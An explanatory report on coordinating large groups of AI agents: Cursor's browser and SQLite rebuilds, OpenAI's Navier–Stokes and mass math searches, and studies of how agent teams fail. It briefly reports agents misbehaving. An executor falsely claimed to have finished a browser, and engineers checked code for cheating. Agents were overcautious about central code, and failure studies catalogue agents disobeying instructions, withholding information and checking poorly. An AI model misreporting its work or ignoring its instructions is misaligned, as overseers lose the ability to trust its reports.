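Lin's team could stop a run but not redirect it, so a gap in the opening instructions could affect a whole week of work. The first version of the browser, for example, had to display pages without JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. The agents settled on an architecture that met this goal but could not be extended into a full browser. Lin describes this as a failure of the specification, since the agents had followed it.

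The instructions also called for a browser built from scratch but did not say how much of it the agents had to write themselves. Agents brought in Taffy, an existing library that calculates page layouts, although layout was a large part of what they were supposed to write. Another agent added an existing JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the one other agents were still writing, and planned to remove it later. Each choice was reasonable for an agent with one narrow task, but nobody had told the agents the purpose of the whole project.

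The later run that banned such libraries also split the code into many self-contained packages. The code was badly broken at first, but the agents got it working again within a few days. Hundreds of agents had previously been compiling one huge program at the same time, and the machine's disk could not keep up. With smaller packages, the agents unexpectedly spent far less time waiting and got through several times as much work.

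Other gaps involved problems that human programmers would have noticed without being told. Agents wrote code that froze or used more and more memory, so Lin's team had to add tools that limited the resources each process could use. To get a fast browser, the team had to enforce time limits as well as ask for speed.

Lin found that small changes in wording had large effects. Planners told to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, but those told to "generate 20-100 tasks" made much more ambitious plans. A prohibition such as "no partial implementations" worked better than a reminder to finish things. Agents given long lists of specific items concentrated on those items and neglected other work. The team also stopped explaining what the models already knew, such as how to program, and described only what was particular to the project. These are an engineer's impressions from many runs, without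 counts, and they may not hold for other models.

Cursor has since made it possible to steer the agents while they work, with a product launched in September 2026. *Introducing Projects*, by Robbins and Lindh, describes how a person chats with one coordinator, which delegates to as many as thousands of agents. The coordinator writes no code itself, so it can take new instructions at any time. According to Cursor, people who mainly use the product merge six times as many changes into their programs, but they may have had more to merge in the first place.

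### Rebuilding a database with the old harness and a new one

For the second project, Cursor's engineers wanted a task with a complete specification, so they chose SQLite, a widely used database engine that stores data in tables and answers queries written in SQL. Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* how agents were given the 835-page SQLite manual and told to implement all of it in Rust. The agents had no access to the internet, SQLite's own code or its tests. The models may still have learned some of that code in training, since it is public, but this would have helped the old and new harnesses alike.

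The score was the share of queries that the finished database answered correctly in sqllogictest, a suite of millions of queries with known answers. The agents were not told about the suite. After each run, engineers also read the code to check for cheating and see whether the agents had covered the manual evenly.

Lin's team compared the harness from the browser project with a new one, using the same four model setups and the same amount of time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the work in one setup, and Grok 4.5 did both in another. In the other two, an expensive Anthropic model, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, did the planning and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work. After four hours, the new harness had scored between 73% and 85%, and the old one between 11% and 77%. The new harness was ahead in every setup, and all four of its runs later reached 100%.

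The old harness sometimes caught up. It also eventually reached 100% with Fable 5 as planner, and it reached 97% with Opus 4.8. But it needed much more code, with 64,305 lines against 9,908 in the Fable mix and 19,013 against 4,645 in the Opus mix. Lin counts only "engine code" here and doesn't define the term.

The widest gap was in the Grok mix. The old harness made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new one's pace, and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same part of the code in incompatible ways. Conflicts were still accelerating when the engineers paused the run. The new harness had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, but much of this difference came from its making far fewer commits. At its early pace, it would have made about 1,900 commits in four hours. That works out to at most about one conflict for every two commits,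 compared with slightly more than one per commit under the old harness. Conflicts per commit therefore fell by at least half, a much smaller drop than the one in total conflicts.

The old harness already had recursive planners and isolated workers, the same hierarchy that had built the browser. In this mix, that hierarchy was not enough to keep agents from getting in one another's way on a smaller program. Lin told Willison that most commits to the browser had no conflicts. This may be because a browser has more separate parts for agents to work on.

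### Five ways the agents got in one another's way

Lin calls the first problem split-brain design, in which two planners that do not know about each other build the same thing differently in different places. In the spreadsheet program, the planner for formulas and the planner for charts might each invent a way to store dates. Under the old harness, the Grok run ended up with 54 packages, three of them for SQL, while the run under the new harness settled on nine early. To prevent the problem, the revised prompts require planners to make design decisions themselves before delegating, and to ensure that no two branches below them decide the same question. The top planner would therefore choose the date format before starting the formula and chart planners.

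Even planners that know about each other can disagree, and some repeatedly undid each other's changes. File-merging software can't resolve these conflicts, because the planners disagree about the design. In the new harness, agents write each decision into a shared design document, and any code that depends on the decision contains a compiler-checked reference to the document. If two planners record contradictory decisions, an agent called a reconciler merges the documents, and the result reaches the affected code through the references.

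Workers also collided without disagreeing, by editing the same file. To resolve a conflict properly, a worker would have to find out what the other agent was trying to do, but workers overwrote the other change or gave up their own. The new harness hands each conflict to a third agent with no stake in either change. In January, Lin had written that workers could handle conflicts themselves, which was one reason for removing the integrator. The new agent does some of the integrator's old job, but it handles only changes that collide, while the integrator checked everything.

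Many of the collisions happened in a few files that had grown very large. Each agent had added a little to a file, and none was responsible for its overall size. In the old Grok run, the file with the most conflicts had 7,771, and 1,173 different agents touched it. Workers can now flag a bloated file, and the harness then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it up. In the new run, the highest number of conflicts in any file was 47.

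The last problem was that agents avoided changing central parts of the program even when those parts were wrong. Lin attributes this excessive caution to training on projects where humans supervise the work. The new harness allows an agent to make a focused change outside its own task, even if it breaks other code, as long as the agent leaves a comment explaining the reason. Everything that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and each agent that runs into the failure finds the comment and updates its own part. The affected agents therefore learn of the change without a planner having to identify them. This method depends on the earlier decision to tolerate broken code and on a strict compiler like Rust's. It would not work for a report or a policy document, because no compiler checks whether the parts agree.

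Ordinary version-control software, which records every change to a program, could not keep up with so many agents, so Cursor wrote its own. Lin says this software peaked at about 1,000 commits a second. That figure can't be from the new Grok run, which made only about eight commits a minute early on.

### Reviewers with different views, and a guide written by agents

During a long run, later work builds on earlier mistakes. Lin's team tried several kinds of reviewing agent to catch these mistakes early. Some reviewers saw everything the worker had done, some saw only the result, and some saw only the program as a whole. The team also varied the models the reviewers ran on. No reviewer caught every mistake, but they tended to miss different ones.

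The benefit of multiple reviews depends on how independent the reviewers are. If three reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, all three will miss the same error only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If they all miss the same errors, the figure stays at 30%. Three copies of one model reading the same text will probably be closer to the second case. Lin suspects that stacking reviews did much to keep quality up, and thinks reviews take few resources compared with the work they check, but does not report how many errors they caught.

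The new harness also gives agents a folder called the Field Guide, which they write and edit themselves. The harness puts the guide's index page into every new agent's context window. The only rule is a limit on the number of lines, which forces agents to choose what to keep. Since a model does not learn from one run to the next, the most useful entries record surprises, such as a test that fails for an unexpected reason, so that later agents do not have to rediscover them. The index bypasses the hierarchy's hand-offs, but any false entry in it would also reach every new agent. Lin calls the early results promising but does not compare runs with and without the guide.

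### What the comparison can and cannot separate

Cursor's engineers changed at least eight things between the two harnesses: the planners' prompts, the design documents, the merging agent, the treatment of large files, the permission to break code, the reviews, the Field Guide and the version-control software. They tested all the changes together, so it's impossible to tell from the results which ones mattered. Some may have had no effect, and a few of the prompt changes may account for most of the gain.

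Lin reports only one run of each harness for each mix. If the two harnesses were equally good, the new one would do better in all four mixes one time in 16 by chance. The size of the gap makes luck a less likely explanation, at least for the Grok mix. But the figures for commits, conflicts and packages all come from the Grok mix, where the old harness did so badly that the engineers stopped it. Cursor also chose SQLite because the old harness had struggled with it, so the new harness may not improve as much on other projects.

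Lin's team had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, but its agents went into runaway spirals unlike anything the other models produced. It seemed to react more strongly to literal and emphasized wording in the prompts. The team did not have time to adjust the prompts, and adjusting them for one model alone would have made the comparison unfair, so they went back to GPT-5.5. That was sensible for comparing harnesses, but the claim of success with every mix therefore covers only the models that worked. The spirals also show that a newer model can make a well-tuned hierarchy fail.

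Outsiders can examine only one of the databases, whose code Cursor published. It came from an extra run, separate from the four mixes, in which Opus 4.8 did both the planning and the work. The engineers graded that run only informally. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), an essay on the blog yage.ai, reports that the database has about 200,000 lines of code and 5,650 tests. According to the essay, it lacks a command-line tool, an interface for programs written in C, and the file locks that let several programs use one database safely. sqllogictest checks only whether queries return the right answers, so a database could score 100% without any of these. The essay wrongly attributes the 70,000 merge conflicts to the browser project, and its author did not independently test the database.

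### What planners and workers cost

Lin gives the highest and lowest costs of the four graded mixes. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the other costs from Cursor's charts, including those of two runs that the engineers did not formally grade.

| Planner | Worker | Total cost | Formally graded |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | Yes |
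| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 | No |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, and usually more than 90%. But in the cheapest run, workers cost only $411, while planners cost $928. Lin's explanation is that only a few steps, such as dividing up the task and settling the design, need the best model. Once a planner has turned a vague goal into explicit instructions, a cheaper model can follow them.

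The fairest comparisons keep the planner the same and change only the worker model. Replacing Opus workers with Composer cut the cost almost fourfold, and replacing Fable workers with Composer cut it ninefold. But the two more expensive runs were not formally graded, so it is unclear whether the extra spending produced a better database.

Lin instead compares the $411 for Composer's workers with the $9,373 for the workers in the GPT-5.5 run, a factor of 23. The Decoder attributes this difference almost entirely to the price per token, but by its own counts the GPT-5.5 workers also used at least about four times as many tokens. They used at least 10 billion of their run's 14.7 billion tokens, while the whole Opus and Composer run used 2.6 billion. The price per token therefore accounts for at most a factor of six. With only one run of each, nobody can tell whether Opus wrote clearer instructions,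 Composer needed fewer tokens for the same work, or the GPT-5.5 run happened to go badly.

Workers used several times as many tokens under Fable 5 as under Opus 4.8, even though Fable 5 is the more expensive planner, at about twice the price per token. The workers under Fable 5 cost over $1,300. Fable 5 itself used so few tokens that its planning bill was slightly lower than Opus's. Its shorter plans may have left more for the workers to figure out, although Lin does not test this.

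Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result. Composer is its own model, and The Decoder reports that SpaceX, which makes Grok, recently bought the company behind Cursor. The three cheapest runs all used worker models from Cursor or SpaceX.

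## Records of mathematical searches with thousands of agents

A search for a mathematical proof can succeed even if most approaches fail, whereas the parts of a browser or a database have to work together, so one planner's mistake can spoil the work of many other agents. In September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in a search for a proof and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A month later it published results on hundreds of other open problems. For most of these problems, a single agent had produced the result from a single prompt.

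### How OpenAI directed the Navier–Stokes search

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. The official problem statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the flow stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI's agents proved C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

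OpenAI began the search on September 1, four days after it started training a new model, because its staff had heard a rumor that someone had solved two famous problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, questions whether OpenAI drew on their unpublished work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work.

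OpenAI's staff first gave the agents all the open Millennium Prize Problems, including Navier–Stokes, and a few other questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of different sizes and could communicate only within their own group. Some groups received versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem and others received C and D, which kept the agents from all pursuing the more popular answer. The mathematician Diego Córdoba recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years earlier nobody believed a breakdown was possible.

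One of the other questions concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI had included it as an easier problem but was still surprised when nearly 100 agents settled it in about 50 hours by proving that such a flow can break down even with no outside force. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and put the Euler proof in their prompts.

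The Euler result may have helped more by showing staff where to send agents than by supplying a method. At a press briefing covered by Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model had solved the Euler problem with a totally different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. If he is right, the Navier–Stokes proof was probably not a simple extension of the Euler proof.

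Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and turn them into new prompts for the others. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. Staff also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

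### Messages, tokens and cost

The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours, an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. The group sent about 8.5 messages a second, and each agent sent one roughly every 20 minutes. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so most of their output was probably their own reasoning and calculations.

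These averages assume that all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, which is unlikely. The Euler group worked for 50 hours. If it started no earlier than the first agents, the agents that staff moved afterwards had at most 38 hours. If the agents sent all 2.7 million messages in those 38 hours, they averaged about 20 a second. The totals may also include other groups that worked on Navier–Stokes without success. In that case, more than 10,000 agents shared the work and the average per agent was lower.

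Even at 8.5 messages a second, the agents could hardly all have read every message. If messages averaged 100 tokens, they would have filled a million-token context window in about 20 minutes. Agents presumably sent most messages to a few others, or posted them in a shared workspace where others could look them up.

Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. These token-based figures exclude what the agents read; for comparison, Cursor's agents read about 25 tokens for each one they wrote. More than half of the output went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, so much of the cost went to finding out which problem to concentrate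 on.

### What people decided and what the agents decided

OpenAI's account makes clear who made most of the main decisions:

| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| Which problems to attempt | Staff |
| Which version of a problem each group received | Staff |
| When to move agents to Navier–Stokes | Staff |
| When to pass insights between groups | Staff |
| Which insights to pass on | Codex, perhaps with staff |
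| How to divide the work within a group | Not stated |
| How to prove the result | The agents |

Each staff decision applied to one or more whole groups, so nobody had to write instructions for individual agents. Staff could move thousands of agents when they saw that the Euler problem had been solved and the Navier–Stokes problem had not. Together, staff and Codex played a role like that of the top planner in Cursor's hierarchy, although OpenAI's account does not show whether the groups had planners of their own.

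Codex's summaries, like reports to a planner, could leave out a minor remark that another group needed. But if all the groups had read one another's work from the start, a plausible but mistaken idea could have spread to everyone, and their attempts would no longer have been independent. OpenAI's staff kept the groups apart at first and shared insights later, which is a reasonable compromise, but they do not report how long they waited or whether they tried other timings.

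The agents also had human mathematics to build on. Quanta Magazine traces the successful strategy to Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth, so it did not meet the terms of the prize problem. The main remaining task, making the force smooth, was much narrower than the original question.

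### Why mathematics suits large groups

Suppose that each approach to a problem has a 0.1% chance of working, independently of the others. If p is the chance for one approach, the chance that at least one of n approaches works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each approach independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 1,000 approaches and over 99.9% with 10,000. The agents do not have to agree or combine their work. But if 10,000 agents try only 50 different approaches, and extra agents on the same approach add nothing, the chance of success is about 5%. Copies of one model are likely to choose the same approaches, so OpenAI had good reason to give groups different versions of the problem and encourage them to vary their methods.

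Someone still has to find the one correct proof among thousands of failures. Lean makes this much easier because it checks every step of a proof, no matter which agent wrote it. If an agent wrongly claims to have a proof, as Cursor's executor wrongly claimed to have finished a browser, Lean rejects it, provided that the statement in Lean matches the intended theorem.

Checking can also help agents build on one another's work. If one agent proves an intermediate result in Lean, another can use it without reading the proof. The compiler in Cursor's projects helped less in this way, because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

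One of OpenAI's October results, described in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), is a 62-page proof about whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and an error in either would leave a gap in it. Without a computer check, a reader would have to work through all three papers to be sure of the main proof.

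Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians asked, so a person still has to compare the two. The comparison is easy for some results. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of one 199-page proof takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition. Lean also cannot determine whether an unfinished idea is promising, which staff and Codex had to judge when they chose which insights to share.

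It is unclear how much computer checking helped the agents coordinate during the Navier–Stokes search. They could run code, so they may have checked intermediate results, but OpenAI mentions Lean only for the 17 hours after the agents had found the proof. Its account does show that Lean let people accept the work of 10,000 agents without reading their messages.

### Four thousand problems, mostly with one prompt each

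On October 6, OpenAI published 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% led to a published result. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The fully solved problems are about 6% of those attempted.

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This arrangement needs almost no coordination. An ordinary program can put each problem into a standard prompt and start an agent on it, and an agent that fails does not hold up the others. The remaining human work comes afterwards. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, and that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others within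 days of the release.

The average October result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's subscription for heavy users, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. The average agent in the Navier–Stokes search wrote 13 million tokens, about as many as a typical October result took in total. By that estimate, the whole Navier–Stokes search used between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as one October result.

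If failed attempts were as short as successful ones, all 4,000 problems together would have taken between 4 and 80 billion tokens, fewer than Navier–Stokes alone. But OpenAI gives the average only for the published results, and an agent may well work longer on a problem it cannot solve.

According to OpenAI, at least one major result did not come from its standard procedure. This was the 199-page proof with the nine-line formal statement, a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved. OpenAI gives no further details about how it was produced. Leech and colleagues infer that the proof used far more computing, which seems likely, but that could mean one agent working for longer, many separate attempts, or a large group of agents.

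### Why the two runs are not a controlled comparison

The October results suggest that agents often do not need to coordinate when a job consists of separate problems that one agent can handle. Large groups may be worth using for problems that a single agent cannot solve, particularly if different agents can work on parts of a long proof. About 3,600 of the October problems produced no published result and are candidates for this approach, but OpenAI has not reported giving them to groups. It also has not reported giving Navier–Stokes to one agent with the October procedure.

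The problems were also selected differently. OpenAI's staff chose Navier–Stokes in advance as one of a handful of famous targets, and concentrated on it after the Euler result. The 372 October problems are the ones that were solved from a much longer list, so a single agent's success on them is weak evidence of its chances on Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI was also still training the model during the Navier–Stokes search. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model, which began training on August 28, had solved more than 100 long-standing problems by September 21. The October agents may therefore have been better mathematicians than the September ones, and a problem that needed a group in early September might not have needed one a month later.

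A fair test of whether communication helped in the Navier–Stokes search would compare it with 10,000 agents that run the same version of the model, use the same number of tokens and work separately. A single agent's failure would not be enough evidence, because 10,000 agents have far more chances to find a proof than one, whether or not they exchange messages. Smaller experiments have made matched comparisons with independent attempts, but OpenAI has published none for this search.

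OpenAI has also not published how the successful group was organized, including whether it had orchestrators, how agents chose their tasks, and who read whose messages. It gives the sizes of only two groups, the Euler group and the one that solved Navier–Stokes, and does not give the total number of groups. It also has not reported whether smaller groups tried the same versions of the problem and failed, which would be the most direct evidence on whether the search needed so many agents.

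The Euler search is the closest thing to a smaller run of the Navier–Stokes search. It took about 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents for 50 hours). The Navier–Stokes search took perhaps 76 to 176 times as much, or 380,000 to 880,000 agent-hours, if 10,000 agents worked for 38 to 88 hours. Some of that difference must reflect the harder problem, and some may be wasted effort from running thousands of agents on similar ideas. A sample of the 2.7 million messages would help separate these two causes by showing how often agents used one another's results and how often they repeated the same work.

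## Controlled comparisons of managed teams, unmanaged teams and single agents

The large runs lack matched comparisons, which researchers have made only with much smaller teams. The largest such study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared single agents with four kinds of team, usually of three agents and at most nine.

### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

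The five arrangements differ in who can send messages to whom:

- A single agent does the whole task.
- In an independent team, three agents work in parallel without messages. The harness joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator divides the work among three agents for up to five rounds and checks what they return.
- In a decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds until they agree. Each can message the others.
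- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its agents can also exchange a few messages directly.

Kim and colleagues tested these five arrangements on six benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks were run, so there were 9 × 5 × 4 + 8 × 5 × 2 = 260 configurations.

The study was meant to give every arrangement the same budget, about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but some of its figures suggest that teams got more. Its settings limit a single agent to 10 steps, while the three agents under an orchestrator can take up to 45 in total. Centralized teams also succeeded about as often as single agents overall but had less than a third as many successes per token, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. If teams did get more tokens, the study is biased in their favor,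 and their losses are stronger evidence than their gains.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent's score | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench | Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
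| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real programs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | Not stated |
| Plancraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were each tested on only 20 tasks, which gives each configuration's score a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the small differences on these two benchmarks mean little.

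The financial tasks divide easily. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. A single agent tended to search sources one after another and not broadly enough. In crafting, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

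### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent scores above about 45%. A good single agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

The threshold comes from an equation they fitted to all 260 results. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z

where z is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the 0.236 held fixed, this puts the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

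The 260 results also come from six benchmarks, so they are not independent of one another. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the −0.236 coefficient was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They still call the threshold their most robust finding, because another coefficient, for the single agent's score on its own, passed the stricter test. But that coefficient only shows that scores are generally higher on tasks that single agents do well on, not that extra agents hurt performance on those tasks.

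The 45% threshold fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The averages in the table fit it less well, because decentralized teams gained on WorkBench, where single agents had their highest average score, and centralized teams lost on Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored only 34.4%. It is probably better to treat the threshold as a reason to test a single agent first than as a rule for when to stop adding agents.

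### What the equation predicts

The full equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning that it predicts 37% of the variation in scores among configurations not used to fit it. Its typical error is still 79% as large as the error from guessing the average score every time (√(1 − 0.373) ≈ 0.79).

Nearly all of the equation's accuracy comes from the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. An equation with only these three variables reaches an R² of 0.360. The other 16 terms, which include every measurement of coordination, add just 0.013. R² had a standard deviation of 0.170 between the subsets used for testing, so this gain could easily be noise.

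The equation was much better at choosing an arrangement than at predicting its score. It picked the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for an equation that used only the model's ability. Ranking five arrangements on a familiar benchmark doesn't require predicting any of their scores well.

It failed on newer models, though. On BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that a hybrid team would win with 56% for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team beat them for every model. Teams still helped the newer models on this benchmark, where the best team beat the single agent by 7% for GPT-5.2 and by about 40% for each Gemini model.

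### Error amplification in traces and in failed tasks

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. They estimated these figures by analyzing the tokens in traces (complete records of runs). The figures describe how much extra work coordination failures cause, not the ratio of failed tasks.

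Single agents failed on about 53% of tasks on average, independent teams on 63% and centralized teams on 54%. Independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and Kim and colleagues put the ratio for failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3. A 17-fold rise in failed tasks would be impossible here, because even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.9 times as often as a single agent.

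It is unclear what the 17.2 figure measures. Independent agents send no messages, and the study records no coordination failures for them. The figure also did not help predict scores once the equation included the other measurements. The study's counts of particular errors are easier to interpret. Centralized teams overlooked established facts at a rate of 8.3%, against a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. Hybrid teams had the most misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

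### How much checking a large task needs

Simple probability gives a clearer picture of failed tasks. Suppose a task has n subtasks that must all be right, and each goes wrong independently with probability e. The ratio of the whole task's failure rate to that of one subtask is

A = [1 − (1 − e)^n] / e

and A can never exceed n. With 10 subtasks and a 2% error rate, the whole fails 18.3% of the time, so A is about 9.1. If an orchestrator catches 75% of the errors and has them repaired, the error rate per subtask falls to 0.5%. The whole then fails 4.9% of the time, which is about 2.4 times the original 2%.

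This amplification comes from the number of subtasks. A single agent that did all ten subtasks with the same error rate would fail just as often. A team does worse than a single agent only if dividing the work adds errors, and better only if its members catch errors that the single agent would miss.

One check is not enough for a large project. If it leaves a 0.5% error rate per subtask, a project with 1,000 subtasks has only a 0.7% chance of a flawless result. If the checks are independent and each catches 75% of the remaining errors, two checks raise that chance to 29%, three to 73% and four to 92%. With each further check, a project can be about four times as large and have the same chance of success.

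Errors that every checker misses limit the chance of a flawless result. If 5% of errors are of this kind, 1,000 subtasks will contain one on average, so that chance cannot exceed 37%, however many checks there are. Projects like Cursor's avoid this limit partly by tolerating small errors and repairing them later.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, found that failures compound as tasks get longer. In one of its examples, a benchmark of travel plans with many simultaneous constraints, stronger reasoning models raised success to about 10%, and adding outside programs and critics to check the plans raised it to about 65%. But the review also found that adding more software around a model does not always make it more reliable.

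### Giving a single agent the same number of tokens

Teams often use more tokens than the single agents in a comparison, so a better score may only reflect more thinking. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) fixed the number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested four models on questions that require combining several facts, and compared a single agent with five team designs: a chain of workers, parallel subtasks, parallel roles, debate, and independent answers with a judge.

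With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debate did best, averaging 37% against the single agent's 29%. With 500, the single agent averaged 39.0%, debate 38.0% and the chain of workers 37.6%. Tran and Kiela found that at 500 tokens and above, the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like an exception, since on one benchmark the single agent scored 60% at 500 tokens and two of the teams scored 66%. However, Tran and Kiela warn that Gemini's budget setting does not control thinking precisely. A single agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of the limit, while a team produced more visible reasoning over several calls.

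Their theoretical argument is that a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the text its writer saw. If Y is the answer, C the full context and M the messages written from it, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information one thing gives about another. An ideal reader of C could always write the messages itself and then answer from them, so it can do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

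The argument depends on one agent reading all of C and using it perfectly. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when this problem is severe enough. If a project generates 10 million tokens of reports, C does not fit in one context window. The inequality also does not account for time, and it assumes that the team finds nothing beyond C, whereas agents with tools can look up new facts in parallel. It is a good reason not to split a short question among several agents, but it is little help in deciding whether to split the work of building a browser.

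### Fourteen ways in which teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures within teams of agents in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Experts read about 150 traces and based their categories on the failures they saw. Human annotators agreed closely when they applied the categories, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A language model then labeled 1,642 traces from seven systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT.

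| Class | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---:|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task instructions; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against one's own reasoning |
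| Verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking partly or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The shares depend somewhat on the sample. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 42%, 37% and 21% from an earlier version with just over 200 traces. Single agents can also repeat steps or stop too early, and without a comparison with them, the shares do not show how many of the failures a single agent would have avoided.

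The middle category, misalignment, probably overstates how often agents misunderstand one another. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) started with 423 traces labeled as misalignment and set aside 258 in which an agent was paired with a helper that only ran code. They then examined 242 traces, most of them from MetaGPT, and found 39 cases where one agent clearly failed to account for what another knew or intended.

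Using language models to label the causes of failures is another weakness. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that models given identical runs and definitions can disagree about why a run failed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several defensible causes, so some of this disagreement may be unavoidable. For example, if a planner gives a vague instruction, a worker guesses wrong and a reviewer misses the error, any of the three could have prevented the failure.

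*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' failure categories to both failed and successful runs by agents using newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, compared with 83% and 43% for Kimi K2 and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Repeated steps were common in both failed and successful runs (71% and 59% for Gemini 3 Flash) and may be a normal part of exploring a problem. Verification is the smallest class in Cemri and colleagues' count, but these results suggest that it matters more than its share implies. They do not prove that bad checking caused the failures, since harder tasks are also harder to check.

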